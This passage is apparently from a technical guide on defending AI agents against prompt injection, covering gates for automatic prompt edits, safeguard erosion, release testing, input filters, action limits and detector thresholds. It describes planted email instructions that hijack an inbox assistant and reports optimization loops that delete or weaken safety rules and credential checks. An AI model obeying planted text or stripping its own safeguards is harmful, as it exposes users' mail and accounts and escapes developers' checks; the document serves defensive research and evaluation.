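The third condition limits the damage from an edit that fixes many tasks but also breaks many. In the first section's example, the new version broke 20 of the 150 tasks the old one passed, or 13.3%, so a 5% cap would reject it. But the cap can also reject an edit that changes nothing, because some tasks fail on a rerun by chance. The developer needs to set the cap above the rate of these chance failures or average several runs of each task.

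Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the usual gate in 20 settings, using four language models on five benchmarks that cover maths, spreadsheets, web search questions, office documents and a simulated household. The regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, was lower with SAGE in 19 settings and the same in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on the office benchmark, OfficeQA, it fell from 42.8% to 0%, and the final score rose from 32.9 to 45.1. Final scores rose in all 20 settings, by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing tasks one by one accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.5.

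A gate that rejects every edit also has a regression rate of zero. SAGE's rate was exactly zero in 13 of the 20 settings, which would be surprising if it had accepted many edits there, since noise alone usually breaks a few tasks. The paper doesn't report how many edits SAGE accepted or what values it used for λ, the significance level and the cap. It also compares SAGE with other gates but not with the unedited agent. SAGE's final scores were higher than the usual gate's, but part of the difference could come from SAGE keeping the original instructions while the usual gate accepted edits that damaged them.

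The 5% level applies to one edit at a time, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A loop that tests 100 worthless edits on the same validation tasks could accept up to five of them on average. The edits that score best will also owe part of their scores to luck, an effect called the winner's curse. The developer needs to compare the final agent with the original on tasks the loop never used.

None of the five benchmarks contains attacks. SAGE needs only a pass or fail for each task, so it could use the strict definition of a pass, but it would weigh all losses equally. An edit that makes the inbox assistant skip a summary would count as much as one that makes it forward the user's mail. A separate gate with a larger λ and a lower cap for tasks with severe attacks would avoid this.

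*GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a newer gate, uses no significance test. It accepts an edit if the average score rises by more than the total loss on the tasks that got worse, divided by the number of tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks this is (*w* − *l*) / *n* > *l* / *n*, or *w* > 2*l*, the same as SAGE's first condition with λ = 2. Three wins and one loss would pass, while the table above requires 12 wins. An accepted edit never lowers the measured score on the tasks the gate checked, but it could lower the score on other tasks, and the measured score can rise by luck. During updates, GUARD also relies on a language model to grade much of the agent's work, so an edit that exploits the grader's mistakes could pass.

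### When accepting edits pays off

Every gate lets through some harmful edits and rejects some good ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, state when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a share *p* of proposed edits would help, by an average of *G* points, and the rest would do harm, by an average of *L*. If the gate accepts a share *a* of the helpful edits and a share *b* of the harmful ones, the agent improves on average when

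*p* × *a* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *L*

Suppose one proposed edit in five is helpful and the rest are harmful, and that helpful edits raise the agent's score by 2 points on average while harmful ones lower it by 2. If a gate accepts 80% of helpful edits and 30% of harmful ones, the average gain per proposal is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32 points and the average loss is 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.48, so the agent gets steadily worse. Accepting only 10% of harmful edits reduces the loss to 0.16 points, and the agent improves. But if harmful edits lower the score by 10 points because they expose the agent to an attack, the agent stops improving once the gate accepts 4% of them.

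Adding a second check lowers *b* only if it catches edits the first one misses. Two checks that each let through 20% of harmful edits will together let through 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they make the same errors. Two model judges that both miss planted instructions would therefore be little better than one. A state check and a model judge are more likely to make different mistakes.

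Cheng and colleagues also found that an update can improve the tasks a gate tests but make the agent worse overall. Their agent repaired code and kept a short note of advice, which it could revise after each of 12 rounds. The tasks belonged to nine families, such as sorting problems and errors at the boundaries of a range. In each of eight sequences, the gate accepted one new note. The agent had seen only boundary errors by then, so the gate had not tested the note on any other family. The note raised the score on boundary errors by 40 points, but the score on another family fell by 46, and the overall score fell in six of the eight sequences.

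Using the same notes only for boundary errors fixed the problem. The average score was 0.816, compared with 0.713 when the agent used them for every task and 0.775 when it never changed its notes. In 27 further sequences, with one note per family, the gate accepted 63 notes and none lowered the overall score. But the agent had been told which family each task belonged to. When a program had to identify the family, 14 of 46 accepted notes lowered the score on some other family. With a different language model that was better at the tasks from the start, none of the ways of storing notes made a clear difference.

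A looser gate did better on average in the 27 sequences, with a final score of 0.953 against 0.862 for the strict gate. Of the 287 notes it accepted, 11 lowered the next overall score, but the gains outweighed these losses, as the condition above allows. None of the tasks contained an attack, though. A developer might accept 11 small losses in code repair but not even one note that tells the inbox assistant to trust instructions in email.

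### When safeguards overlap

Even a gate that measures harm directly can miss damage from an edit. Suppose the inbox assistant's instructions say that it must never follow orders in an email and must ask the user before forwarding anything to a new address. If either rule alone would stop an attack, the assistant will still pass every attacked task after an edit deletes one of them. The gate therefore can't detect the deletion, even though the assistant now depends on a single rule.

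In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured how often gates let this happen. One of their agents carried out tasks in simulated apps, using notes that contained login details. In some tasks, the note for the app it needed held another person's login. Four written safeguards protected that person. Every note carried the owner's name, and instructions told the agent to check a noted login against the user's own, to check the account after logging in, and to use only the user's credentials. The other agent deleted old files and locks in a simulated computer system, where a careless command would also delete something still in use. It had four safeguards too, including a rule to ask the owner first.

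They tested all 16 combinations of the four safeguards. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, either the owner's name or the login check was enough to keep misuse at or below 5%, their threshold for calling a set of instructions protected. Deleting a safeguard caused new misuse in 1.6% of the risky tasks when another working safeguard remained, and in 42.2% when it was the last one that worked. A gate that tested four risky tasks would detect a deletion that left a working safeguard in place only about 6% of the time.

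So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gates. In 393 of them, they proposed deleting one safeguard at each step to see whether the gate would stop it. Each test batch usually had 40 tasks, about four of them risky. In the app experiments, a greedy gate, which accepts any edit that solves more tasks than before, accepted 48% of the deletions. A paired gate, which uses the same test as SAGE with λ = 1, accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended with the other person's account unprotected, but none of the six paired loops did. The greedy gate's final agents also completed fewer harmless tasks than the original (35.8% compared with 40.0%), so the loss of safety didn't bring better performance. Most of the apparent improvements the greedy gate accepted were due to chance.

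The paired gate's caution also leads it to reject useful edits. When an edit really raised the success rate by 7.5 points, the paired gate accepted it in 8% of batches and the greedy gate in 96%. Relaxing the significance level from 5% to 20% raised the paired gate's acceptance rate for this edit to 54%, but the gate then also accepted 17% of deletions that left another working safeguard in place.

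A significance test also gives no protection when a safeguard really does prevent the agent from finishing tasks. In the file-deletion experiment, the agent had to ask an owner before deleting anything, and on some tasks the owner never replied. So and colleagues varied how often this happened to control how often the safeguard kept the agent from finishing. The table shows how many of six loops with a paired gate ended up unprotected.

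| Harmless tasks lost to the safeguard | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | not tested | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | not tested | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | not tested |

Larger batches let the gate delete safeguards that cause failures on a smaller share of harmless tasks. A deletion that breaks nothing needs five wins to pass, whatever the batch size. If a safeguard makes the agent fail 15% of harmless tasks, deleting it wins about three tasks in a batch of 20 but five or six in a batch of 40. The gate works correctly in both cases, because the deletion does raise the success rate. The mistake is judging a safeguard by a score that counts the failures it causes but hardly any of its benefit. The results for batches of 120 tasks are less certain, because those batches drew repeatedly from only 60 tasks of each kind. If each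 task had been counted once, the gate would have rejected 4 of the 10 deletions it accepted.

The lost safeguards can matter later, when the developer changes the model. In one loop, the gate rejected any edit that caused visible new misuse in its batch, but it accepted three deletions that left only the login check. With the same remaining instructions, the agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs on the original model and 57.5% on the weaker Qwen3-30B. The weaker model relied mainly on the owner's name. With Qwen3-30B, agents that kept the name and at least one other safeguard misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for agents without the name.

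Most developers would see a smaller contrast. Qwen3-30B completed only about 5% of harmless tasks in the apps, so few people would choose it for this work. Given the same instructions, two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5% of runs. The danger is greatest for developers who switch to a cheaper model or send some of their tasks to one.

Neither environment involved an attacker. When So and colleagues tried four attacks on AgentDojo with no safeguards, the attacks succeeded in only 6 of 240 runs, too few to test whether overlapping safeguards would erode in the same way. They had also registered 177 predictions before running the relevant tests, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 came out as predicted, 5 pointed in the predicted direction but were weaker or stronger than expected, and in 2 a gate that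 checked for harm did worse than predicted. The general mechanism is well supported, but the exact point at which a gate fails will probably differ for other agents.

### A release procedure

A gate inside an improvement loop should accept an edit only when there is evidence that it helps, because the developer loses little by keeping the old instructions. Developers can have other reasons to release an update, such as lower cost or the retirement of the old model, so for a release it makes more sense to require evidence that the update does no serious harm. This requires a non-inferiority test on each score, using margins chosen in advance and tasks that weren't used to build the update.

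Here is a made-up result for a new version of the inbox assistant, with 800 tasks of each kind. In the last row, a task counts as lost if the attacker succeeds only against the new version and gained if the attacker succeeds only against the old one.

| Score | Lost | Gained | Estimated loss | Upper limit | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks passed | 30 | 34 | −0.5 points | 1.1 points | 2 points | Pass |
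| Hard benign tasks passed | 40 | 28 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points | 3 points | Fail |
| Attacked tasks passed | 36 | 60 | −3.0 points | −1.0 point | 2 points | Pass |
| Attacks that succeeded | 6 | 20 | −1.8 points | −0.7 points | 0.5 points | Pass |

The new version resists attacks better, but it may now too often treat harmless text that sounds like an order as an attack. An average of the four scores would hide this. The developer can fix the problem or run more hard benign tasks to estimate it more precisely. The limits assume independent tasks and would be wider if many tasks shared a user request.

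Developers should use the same tests to compare each new release with both the current version and a fixed earlier one. If they compare each release only with the version before it, five updates that each lower the score by 1.5 points could all pass a test that allows a 2-point drop, even though together they would lower the score by 7.5 points.

Before automatic editing begins, the developer should mark the safety text and prevent the loop from changing it. In a test by So and colleagues, four loops had this protection but otherwise let a language model rewrite the instructions freely. All four kept their safeguards and completed more harmless tasks than the loops without this protection. In the file-deletion experiment, protecting only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops safe but lowered success on harmless tasks by 5 points.

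Protecting the safety text doesn't stop an edit elsewhere from undermining it. One of the four loops added a tip that discouraged extra account checks. In another test by So and colleagues, GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, left every credential rule intact, but two of its three final versions turned the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. Those versions caused no misuse with the original model, but with Qwen3-30B they caused misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs. Someone should therefore read every accepted change, including those outside the safety text.

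The next step is to remove one safeguard at a time and run the attacked tasks again. If the inbox assistant has four safeguards, this means four extra tests. A version that stays safe in all four can lose any one of its safeguards without exposing the user. A gate that required this left no agent unprotected in six app loops, while the greedy gate left five of the six unprotected, and it did not lower success on harmless tasks. In the file-deletion experiment, where the safeguards stopped the agent from finishing many tasks, the same requirement lowered success on harmless tasks by 35 points. The developer then has to decide whether to accept that loss for the sake of a backup safeguard or find a backup that interferes less with harmless tasks.

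These tests check whether a safeguard is present and whether the others work without it, so they can miss a safeguard that has become weaker. In all three loops where a language model could rewrite the text under this gate, the model weakened the login check and the gate accepted the change. Testing each safeguard with the others removed would show whether it still works as well as before. All of these tests have to be repeated when the model changes, even if the instructions stay the same, because a new model may rely on different safeguards.

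The developer can first release an update that passes to a small share of users. This stage works well for finding faults that affect ordinary work. If the old and new versions each handle 10,000 tasks and about 90% succeed, the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.42 points, so the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.2 points. When nobody can check every task, the developer can track users' complaints and repeated requests instead of measuring success directly.

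A staged release provides much less evidence about attacks. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, those 10,000 tasks include only about ten. Even if all ten attacks failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 31%. The developer may also not recognize a successful attack, because the user still gets a normal-looking summary. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the tests before release, although the assistant's logs can contain warning signs, such as mail sent to addresses the user has never used.

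The developer should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, for example one confirmed leak or a 2-point drop in completed tasks, and should practise the rollback before the release. The model version, instructions, notes, tool code and filter settings must be restored together, because the old model may behave differently with the new instructions. If the new version has saved a planted instruction in its notes, restoring the old model alone will leave it there. The developer can restore the notes from a copy made before the release, then check any later notes the user needs and add them back. A provider may also withdraw the old model, in which case the developer needs another tested version to fall back on. Since a rollback can't recall mail the assistant has already sent, new versions should ask for approval before taking actions that can't be undone until the staged release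 is complete.

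## Filter what the agent reads

A developer can also protect an agent without updating it, by checking the text that passes between the agent and its tools. Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to summarize the morning's mail. The mail tool returns three messages in one result: a meeting time, a colleague's list of jobs for the week, and a stranger's note telling the assistant to forward the user's mail.

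A detector blocks the whole result if it classifies it as unsafe. A sanitizer deletes the suspect part and passes on the rest. A minimizer removes unnecessary information from the requests the agent sends to its tools. It doesn't change what the agent reads, so it helps only after the agent has followed the note's instructions and tried to forward the mail. The table shows what the agent receives in each case.

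| Design | Correct decision | False alarm | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | A notice in place of all three messages | The same notice, on a morning with no stranger's note | All three messages |
| Sanitizer | The meeting time and the jobs | The meeting time without the jobs | All three messages |
| Minimizer | All three messages, then confirmation of an email with the user's mail stripped out | All three messages, then an error from a tool that didn't get what it needed | All three messages, then confirmation that the mail went to the stranger |

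Even when the detector is right, the user loses the summary, because the harmless messages are removed along with the note. Checking smaller pieces of text reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors as sanitizers, splitting each tool result into sentences and deleting only the flagged ones. Two of them, PIGuard and ProtectAI, still cut benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model. With PIGuard, the benign utility of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

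In one example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an injection. PIGuard deleted the bill's heading and nearly all of the attacker's message, but left one sentence telling the agent to fill in missing details without asking. Both the attack and the payment failed. No filter could have made this task succeed, because the injection had overwritten the amounts on the bill, a defect of AgentDojo described earlier.

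### How DataFilter learns what to delete

DataFilter, the sanitizer from the CV example in the first section, is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it to copy a text without any injections. They started with 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to. For every example they made one clean copy and three attacked copies, which contained an instruction taken from a different example. Training then minimized

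loss = −log P(clean text | user's instruction, text received)

The correct output for a clean copy is the whole text, so the filter learns not to delete harmless material. The injection came at the start of the attacked copies 20% of the time, at the end 20%, and at a random point otherwise.

Early versions of the filter sometimes added a made-up ending to the text after deleting an injection. Wang and colleagues therefore shortened or removed the original text in 35% of the attacked copies, which taught the filter to stop where its input ended.

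The filter needs the user's instruction to tell which commands belong in the text. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the user's instruction, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but only because the filter deleted everything that looked like a command, so it would also have deleted the colleague's list of jobs.

Wang and colleagues found that some of the attacks DataFilter missed were disguised as a necessary step of the user's task. The training probably also explains this weakness, because the simulated injections came from unrelated examples and the filter could learn to delete whatever had nothing to do with the task.

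Tools often return data in JSON, a format with strict punctuation that a filter can break by rewriting a whole document. DataFilter's code therefore takes the document apart, filters each label and value separately and puts it back together. The developer also has to supply a short version of the user's request, because the filter works poorly when the request comes with pages of tool descriptions and policies. Wang and colleagues estimate that filtering adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task.

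### Results on AgentDojo

Wang and colleagues compared DataFilter with several other defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's model. PromptGuard is a small detector from Meta. DataSentinel, also a detector, gives a deliberately vulnerable language model the text and tells it to repeat a code. If the model fails to repeat the code, presumably because an injection distracted it, DataSentinel flags the text. PromptArmor is a sanitizer that asks a second language model, here GPT-4.1, to quote any injection, then deletes the closest match to that quote from the text. The sandwich defence deletes nothing and repeats the user's request after each tool result.

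The table gives results for an attack that presents the injection as an important message to deal with first.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 25.9% |
| DataSentinel | 36.6% | 45.1% | 36.7% |
| Sandwich | 82.5% | 68.3% | 21.8% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 67.1% | 2.5% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 72.5% | 0.2% |

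Here, utility under attack uses the loose definition, which counts only task completion. DataFilter would also rank first under the strict definition, because it would score at least 72.3% and no other defence exceeds 68.3%.

DataFilter completed two fewer of the 97 clean tasks than the undefended agent, and PromptArmor completed nine fewer. The two-task difference could easily be due to chance. But even if no other task's outcome changed, the one-sided upper limit for the loss would be 4.4 percentage points, so DataFilter would fail a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. PromptArmor's result is less certain because Wang and colleagues tested their own version, as its developers hadn't released their code.

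The sandwich defence is worth considering because it roughly halved the attack success rate and raised utility under attack by more than 20 points, with no measured loss on clean tasks.

DataFilter did worse in an independent test. When Ma and colleagues used the same type of attack against GPT-4o-mini, 12.6% of attacks succeeded despite the filter. They left out AgentDojo's workspace tasks and used a weaker agent, and either change could explain some of the difference. A developer who uses another model should therefore measure the filter's benefit again.

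### Why false alarms cost agents more

DataSentinel cut benign utility on AgentDojo by more than half but had almost no effect on AlpacaEval2, which tests answers to single instructions. On AlpacaEval2, a judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to a reference model's 54.0% of the time without a defence and 53.6% of the time with DataSentinel.

One reason is that AlpacaEval2 gives a detector little to check. Only 208 of its 805 instructions come with any data, and Wang and colleagues say that its simple tasks don't trigger false alarms. AgentDojo, by contrast, contains emails and to-do lists full of commands. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) also found that most false alarms came from harmless text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation.

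Agents also read several tool results per task, and a detector can wrongly block any of them. If it wrongly blocks one in ten and a task needs five, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Long conversations can make this much worse. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that on τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa lowered GPT-4o's benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%.

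The 36.6% figure for DataSentinel may still exaggerate the damage. In the same experiment, the agent completed 63.0% of user tasks when the test included a plain injection, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why it did better under attack. Workspace tasks make up a larger share of the attacked cases than of the clean ones, but that could account for at most 18 points of the 26-point difference.

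### Clean the results or trim the requests

The sanitizer and minimizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections* are ordinary language models with short prompts and no special training. The sanitizer reads the user's task and a tool result, then rewrites the result without any injection unrelated to the task. The minimizer reads the task, a description of the tool and the agent's request, and keeps only the information the tool needs. The table shows their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

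| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The minimizer mainly stops attacks that steal data. It does little against an instruction to delete a file, because the request contains no unnecessary information to remove. It also sometimes removes details the user's task requires. Adding the minimizer to the sanitizer lowered benign utility by another 16 points with no measured gain in security, since the sanitizer had already stopped every attack in the test.

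It is unclear how much the sanitizer itself lowers benign utility, because the paper's appendix lists its score as 67.7% instead of 74.1%. The lower figure is probably correct because, like the paper's other overall scores, it equals the average of the results for the four applications. In that case, the sanitizer reduced benign utility by 15 points, slightly more than the minimizer did.

The paper warns against reading too much into its perfect security scores. It argues that when such a simple defence stops every attack, the benchmark's attacks are too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones. A sequence of stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks raised the attack success rate against the sanitizer to 30%.

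### Find out how the filter lost a task

A filter can lose a task in four ways, and each calls for a different fix.

| Loss | What happens to the inbox assistant | What the log shows | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked input | The detector withholds all three messages | The filter withheld a result the task needed, and the agent couldn't get the information elsewhere | Check each message separately |
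| Needed content removed | The sanitizer deletes the colleague's jobs | The original result contains needed text that the filtered one lacks | Give the filter the user's request, or train it on more hard benign inputs |
| Task abandoned after a block | The filter withholds only the stranger's note, but the assistant stops without summarizing the rest | The agent had everything it needed and stopped after the block notice | Reword the notice and tell the agent to continue |
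| Attack got through | The filter passes the note and the assistant forwards the mail | The filtered result still contains the planted instruction, and the agent acted on it | Improve the filter or restrict the agent's actions |

To tell these apart, the developer needs to log every tool result before and after filtering, the filter's decisions, and the agent's tool calls and final answer. The sanitizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections* makes this easier by returning a short explanation of what it removed and a label for whether the original was safe. For a minimizer, the developer should also log each request before and after trimming.

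For each failed run, the developer can work through the log in this order:

1. Check whether the attacker's goal was met, or whether the agent acted on planted text that the filter had missed. Either means that an attack got through.
2. If not, list the information a correct answer requires and look for it in the filtered results. If it's missing, see whether the filter withheld the whole result or deleted part of it.
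3. If the agent had all the information, see whether it gave up after a block notice.
4. If none of these fits, treat the failure as the agent's own mistake until a rerun suggests otherwise.

One run can contain more than one error. A sanitizer might delete the colleague's jobs but miss the stranger's note, and the developer should record both, because fixing one won't fix the other.

The developer can't prove from the log that the filter caused the failure, but can test this by rerunning the task several times with both the filter and the planted text removed. If the agent now usually succeeds, the filter was responsible. If it fails about as often as before, something else is wrong.

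*Indirect Prompt Injections* shows why this rerun is useful. The paper examines nine clean tasks on which the agent did worse with the sanitizer in at least two of three repetitions. It attributes two losses to the sanitizer removing needed content and seven to mistakes the agent made despite receiving the information. But if those seven mistakes were random, the agent should have improved on about as many other tasks, and benign utility wouldn't have fallen by 9 to 15 points. The sanitizer may have contributed to some of the seven mistakes, perhaps by rewording the results or changing their layout. The two removals are also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the sanitizer had no false positives.

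### Limit what the agent may do

A filter can stop only the attacks it recognizes. The developer can instead restrict the agent's actions, so that an attack does less harm if the agent obeys it. The inbox assistant, for example, needs to read mail to summarize it, but it doesn't need to send any.

A simple defence called Tool Filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it had an attack success rate of 6.9%, benign utility of 68.0% and utility under attack of 62.1%. DataFilter did better on all three measures. Choosing tools in advance also can't help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user, for example when the user asks the assistant to send a reply.

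Progent sets more detailed limits. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, such as a particular recipient. It can update these rules as tool results arrive. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that breaks the rules.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced part of Progent's evaluation with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It combined eight user requests from each of three AgentDojo applications with every attacker goal and ran the whole test three times.

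| Application | Attack success rate, without → with Progent | Utility under attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% → 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent prevented most of the successful attacks, but the agent completed 40% fewer user tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Part of the loss on Slack may not count as a loss under the strict definition. Without Progent, the rates of completed user tasks and successful attacks on Slack add up to more than 100%, so the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 6% of runs. On workspace, Progent halved the number of completed tasks, and this explanation doesn't apply because no attack succeeded there even without a defence.

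The test is too small to show how large these losses usually are, because the workspace result depends on only eight user requests. Narisetty and colleagues didn't report benign utility, and their study hasn't been peer reviewed. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They also used the same small model to write Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers used GPT-4o.

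Ma and colleagues found that Progent, with GPT-4o writing the rules, lowered benign utility on AgentDojo by at most 7 points. The drop was much larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 46.7% without a defence to less than 7% with Progent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 36.7% to less than 7%.

Progent may struggle with open-ended tasks because the user's request doesn't specify which actions the agent will need. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the rules can't include the right tools until the agent has read the list. Ma and colleagues found that for many such requests Progent's rules allowed the agent only to read, which blocked the attack but also kept the agent from finishing the user's task. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions may instead let an attack through, because an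 attacker can add an item that looks like any other job on the list. It therefore makes sense to score precise and open-ended requests separately before choosing between a filter and limits on actions.

Limits on actions also don't protect the text the agent writes. A planted note could make the inbox assistant tell its user, without using a forbidden tool, that a meeting has been cancelled. A filter could still catch that note, so a developer may want both defences. They should test them together, because each may block tasks that the other allows.

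## Set how sensitive the filter is

Most detectors give each input a score from 0 to 1 and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a detector checks the inbox assistant's messages one at a time and scores the stranger's note 0.92, the colleague's list of jobs 0.70 and the meeting time 0.02. A threshold of 0.50 blocks both the note and the list, 0.80 blocks only the note, and 0.95 blocks nothing. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

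If a harmless input scores higher than an attack, no threshold can block the attack and let the harmless input through. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that the detector PIGuard gives the highest possible score, 1.00, to "Password updated.", a harmless message from an AgentDojo tool. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a detector on 1,472 hard benign prompts, many of them about security. The detector scored 32% of them at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower. Moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore barely change the number of false alarms, so such a detector needs different training.

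### Why the area under the curve can mislead

An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Papers often summarize it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The AUC averages sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, but an agent can usually tolerate only very low ones. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector that catches no attacks at those rates could still have an AUC of 0.99.

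A detector with a higher AUC can catch fewer attacks at a low false positive rate. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question. GPT-5.5 had the higher AUC (0.897 against 0.871), but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 8.4% of attacks and Jev caught 12.5%. Liu found a similar reversal when a small detector called Sheltron also received the user's request. Its AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

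### False alarms add up over a task

Even a low false positive rate adds up when a task needs many tool results. If a filter wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless results and its errors are independent, then for a task with *n* results

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the filter has a 1% false positive rate per result and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 results is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep that chance at 2%, the developer needs a false positive rate of 1 − 0.98^(1/20), or about 0.1% per result.

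Showing that a false-alarm rate is this low takes about 3,700 independent harmless results with no false alarms. The best detector in Liu's tests, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.1%. At that rate, about a fifth of tasks with 20 results would have at least one false alarm.

False alarms often cluster in the same tasks, because a tool tends to return similar text each time. With a 1% false-alarm rate per result and 20 results per task, anywhere from 1% to 20% of tasks could be affected. The share is 1% if the filter flags every result in the affected tasks, and 20% if no task has more than one false alarm.

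Liu measured the share of tasks directly, using a script that made the tool calls AgentDojo lists for each task and passed the harmless results to each detector. The table shows each detector's false alarms at its default threshold and the share of attacks it catches when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
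|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more results than ProtectAI but affected far fewer tasks. The tasks had about 3.5 results on average, so if errors were independent, both detectors would have affected a little over 70% of the tasks. Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

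Clustered errors affect fewer tasks, but they are more persistent. If the filter always flags the calendar tool's confirmation message, every request to add a meeting will fail, even on a retry. These errors are also easy to correct, because the developer can exempt fixed messages that no outsider can alter.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 inputs, the filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks and also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are for actual attacks.

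Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that computer intrusion detectors had this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

Test sets that contain too many attacks overstate a filter's precision. Shire and Kim calculate that precision would fall from 89% when 1 in 10 inputs is an attack to 43% at 1 in 100 and 7% at 1 in 1,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of an attack in an agent's actions, and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

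Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector with an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, and at 0.1% only 0.4% would be. This percentage, the detector's precision, also depends on how many of the harmless sessions resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if none of them did and 3.9% if all of them did. A developer who reports precision therefore needs to state both the attack rate and the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks.

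### Weigh the two errors by their costs

It can still make sense to block an input that is probably harmless. Let *p* be the probability that it is an attack, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed attack. Blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and letting the input through costs *p* × *M*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, the filter should block anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being an attack. It should therefore act on an alarm that is right 9% of the time. If a missed attack is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 in 6, and the filter should ignore that alarm.

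*M* is the average harm per missed attack, including attacks the agent resists. If a leak is as bad as 100 lost summaries but the inbox assistant obeys only 5% of the planted notes it reads, *M* is 5 lost summaries. An update that makes the agent more resistant lowers *M*, which can turn a useful filter into a harmful one.

The rule also assumes that correctly blocking an attack loses nothing. If blocking a real attack also loses the summary, the cutoff becomes *F* / *M*, which is almost the same as the original cutoff when *M* is much larger than *F*.

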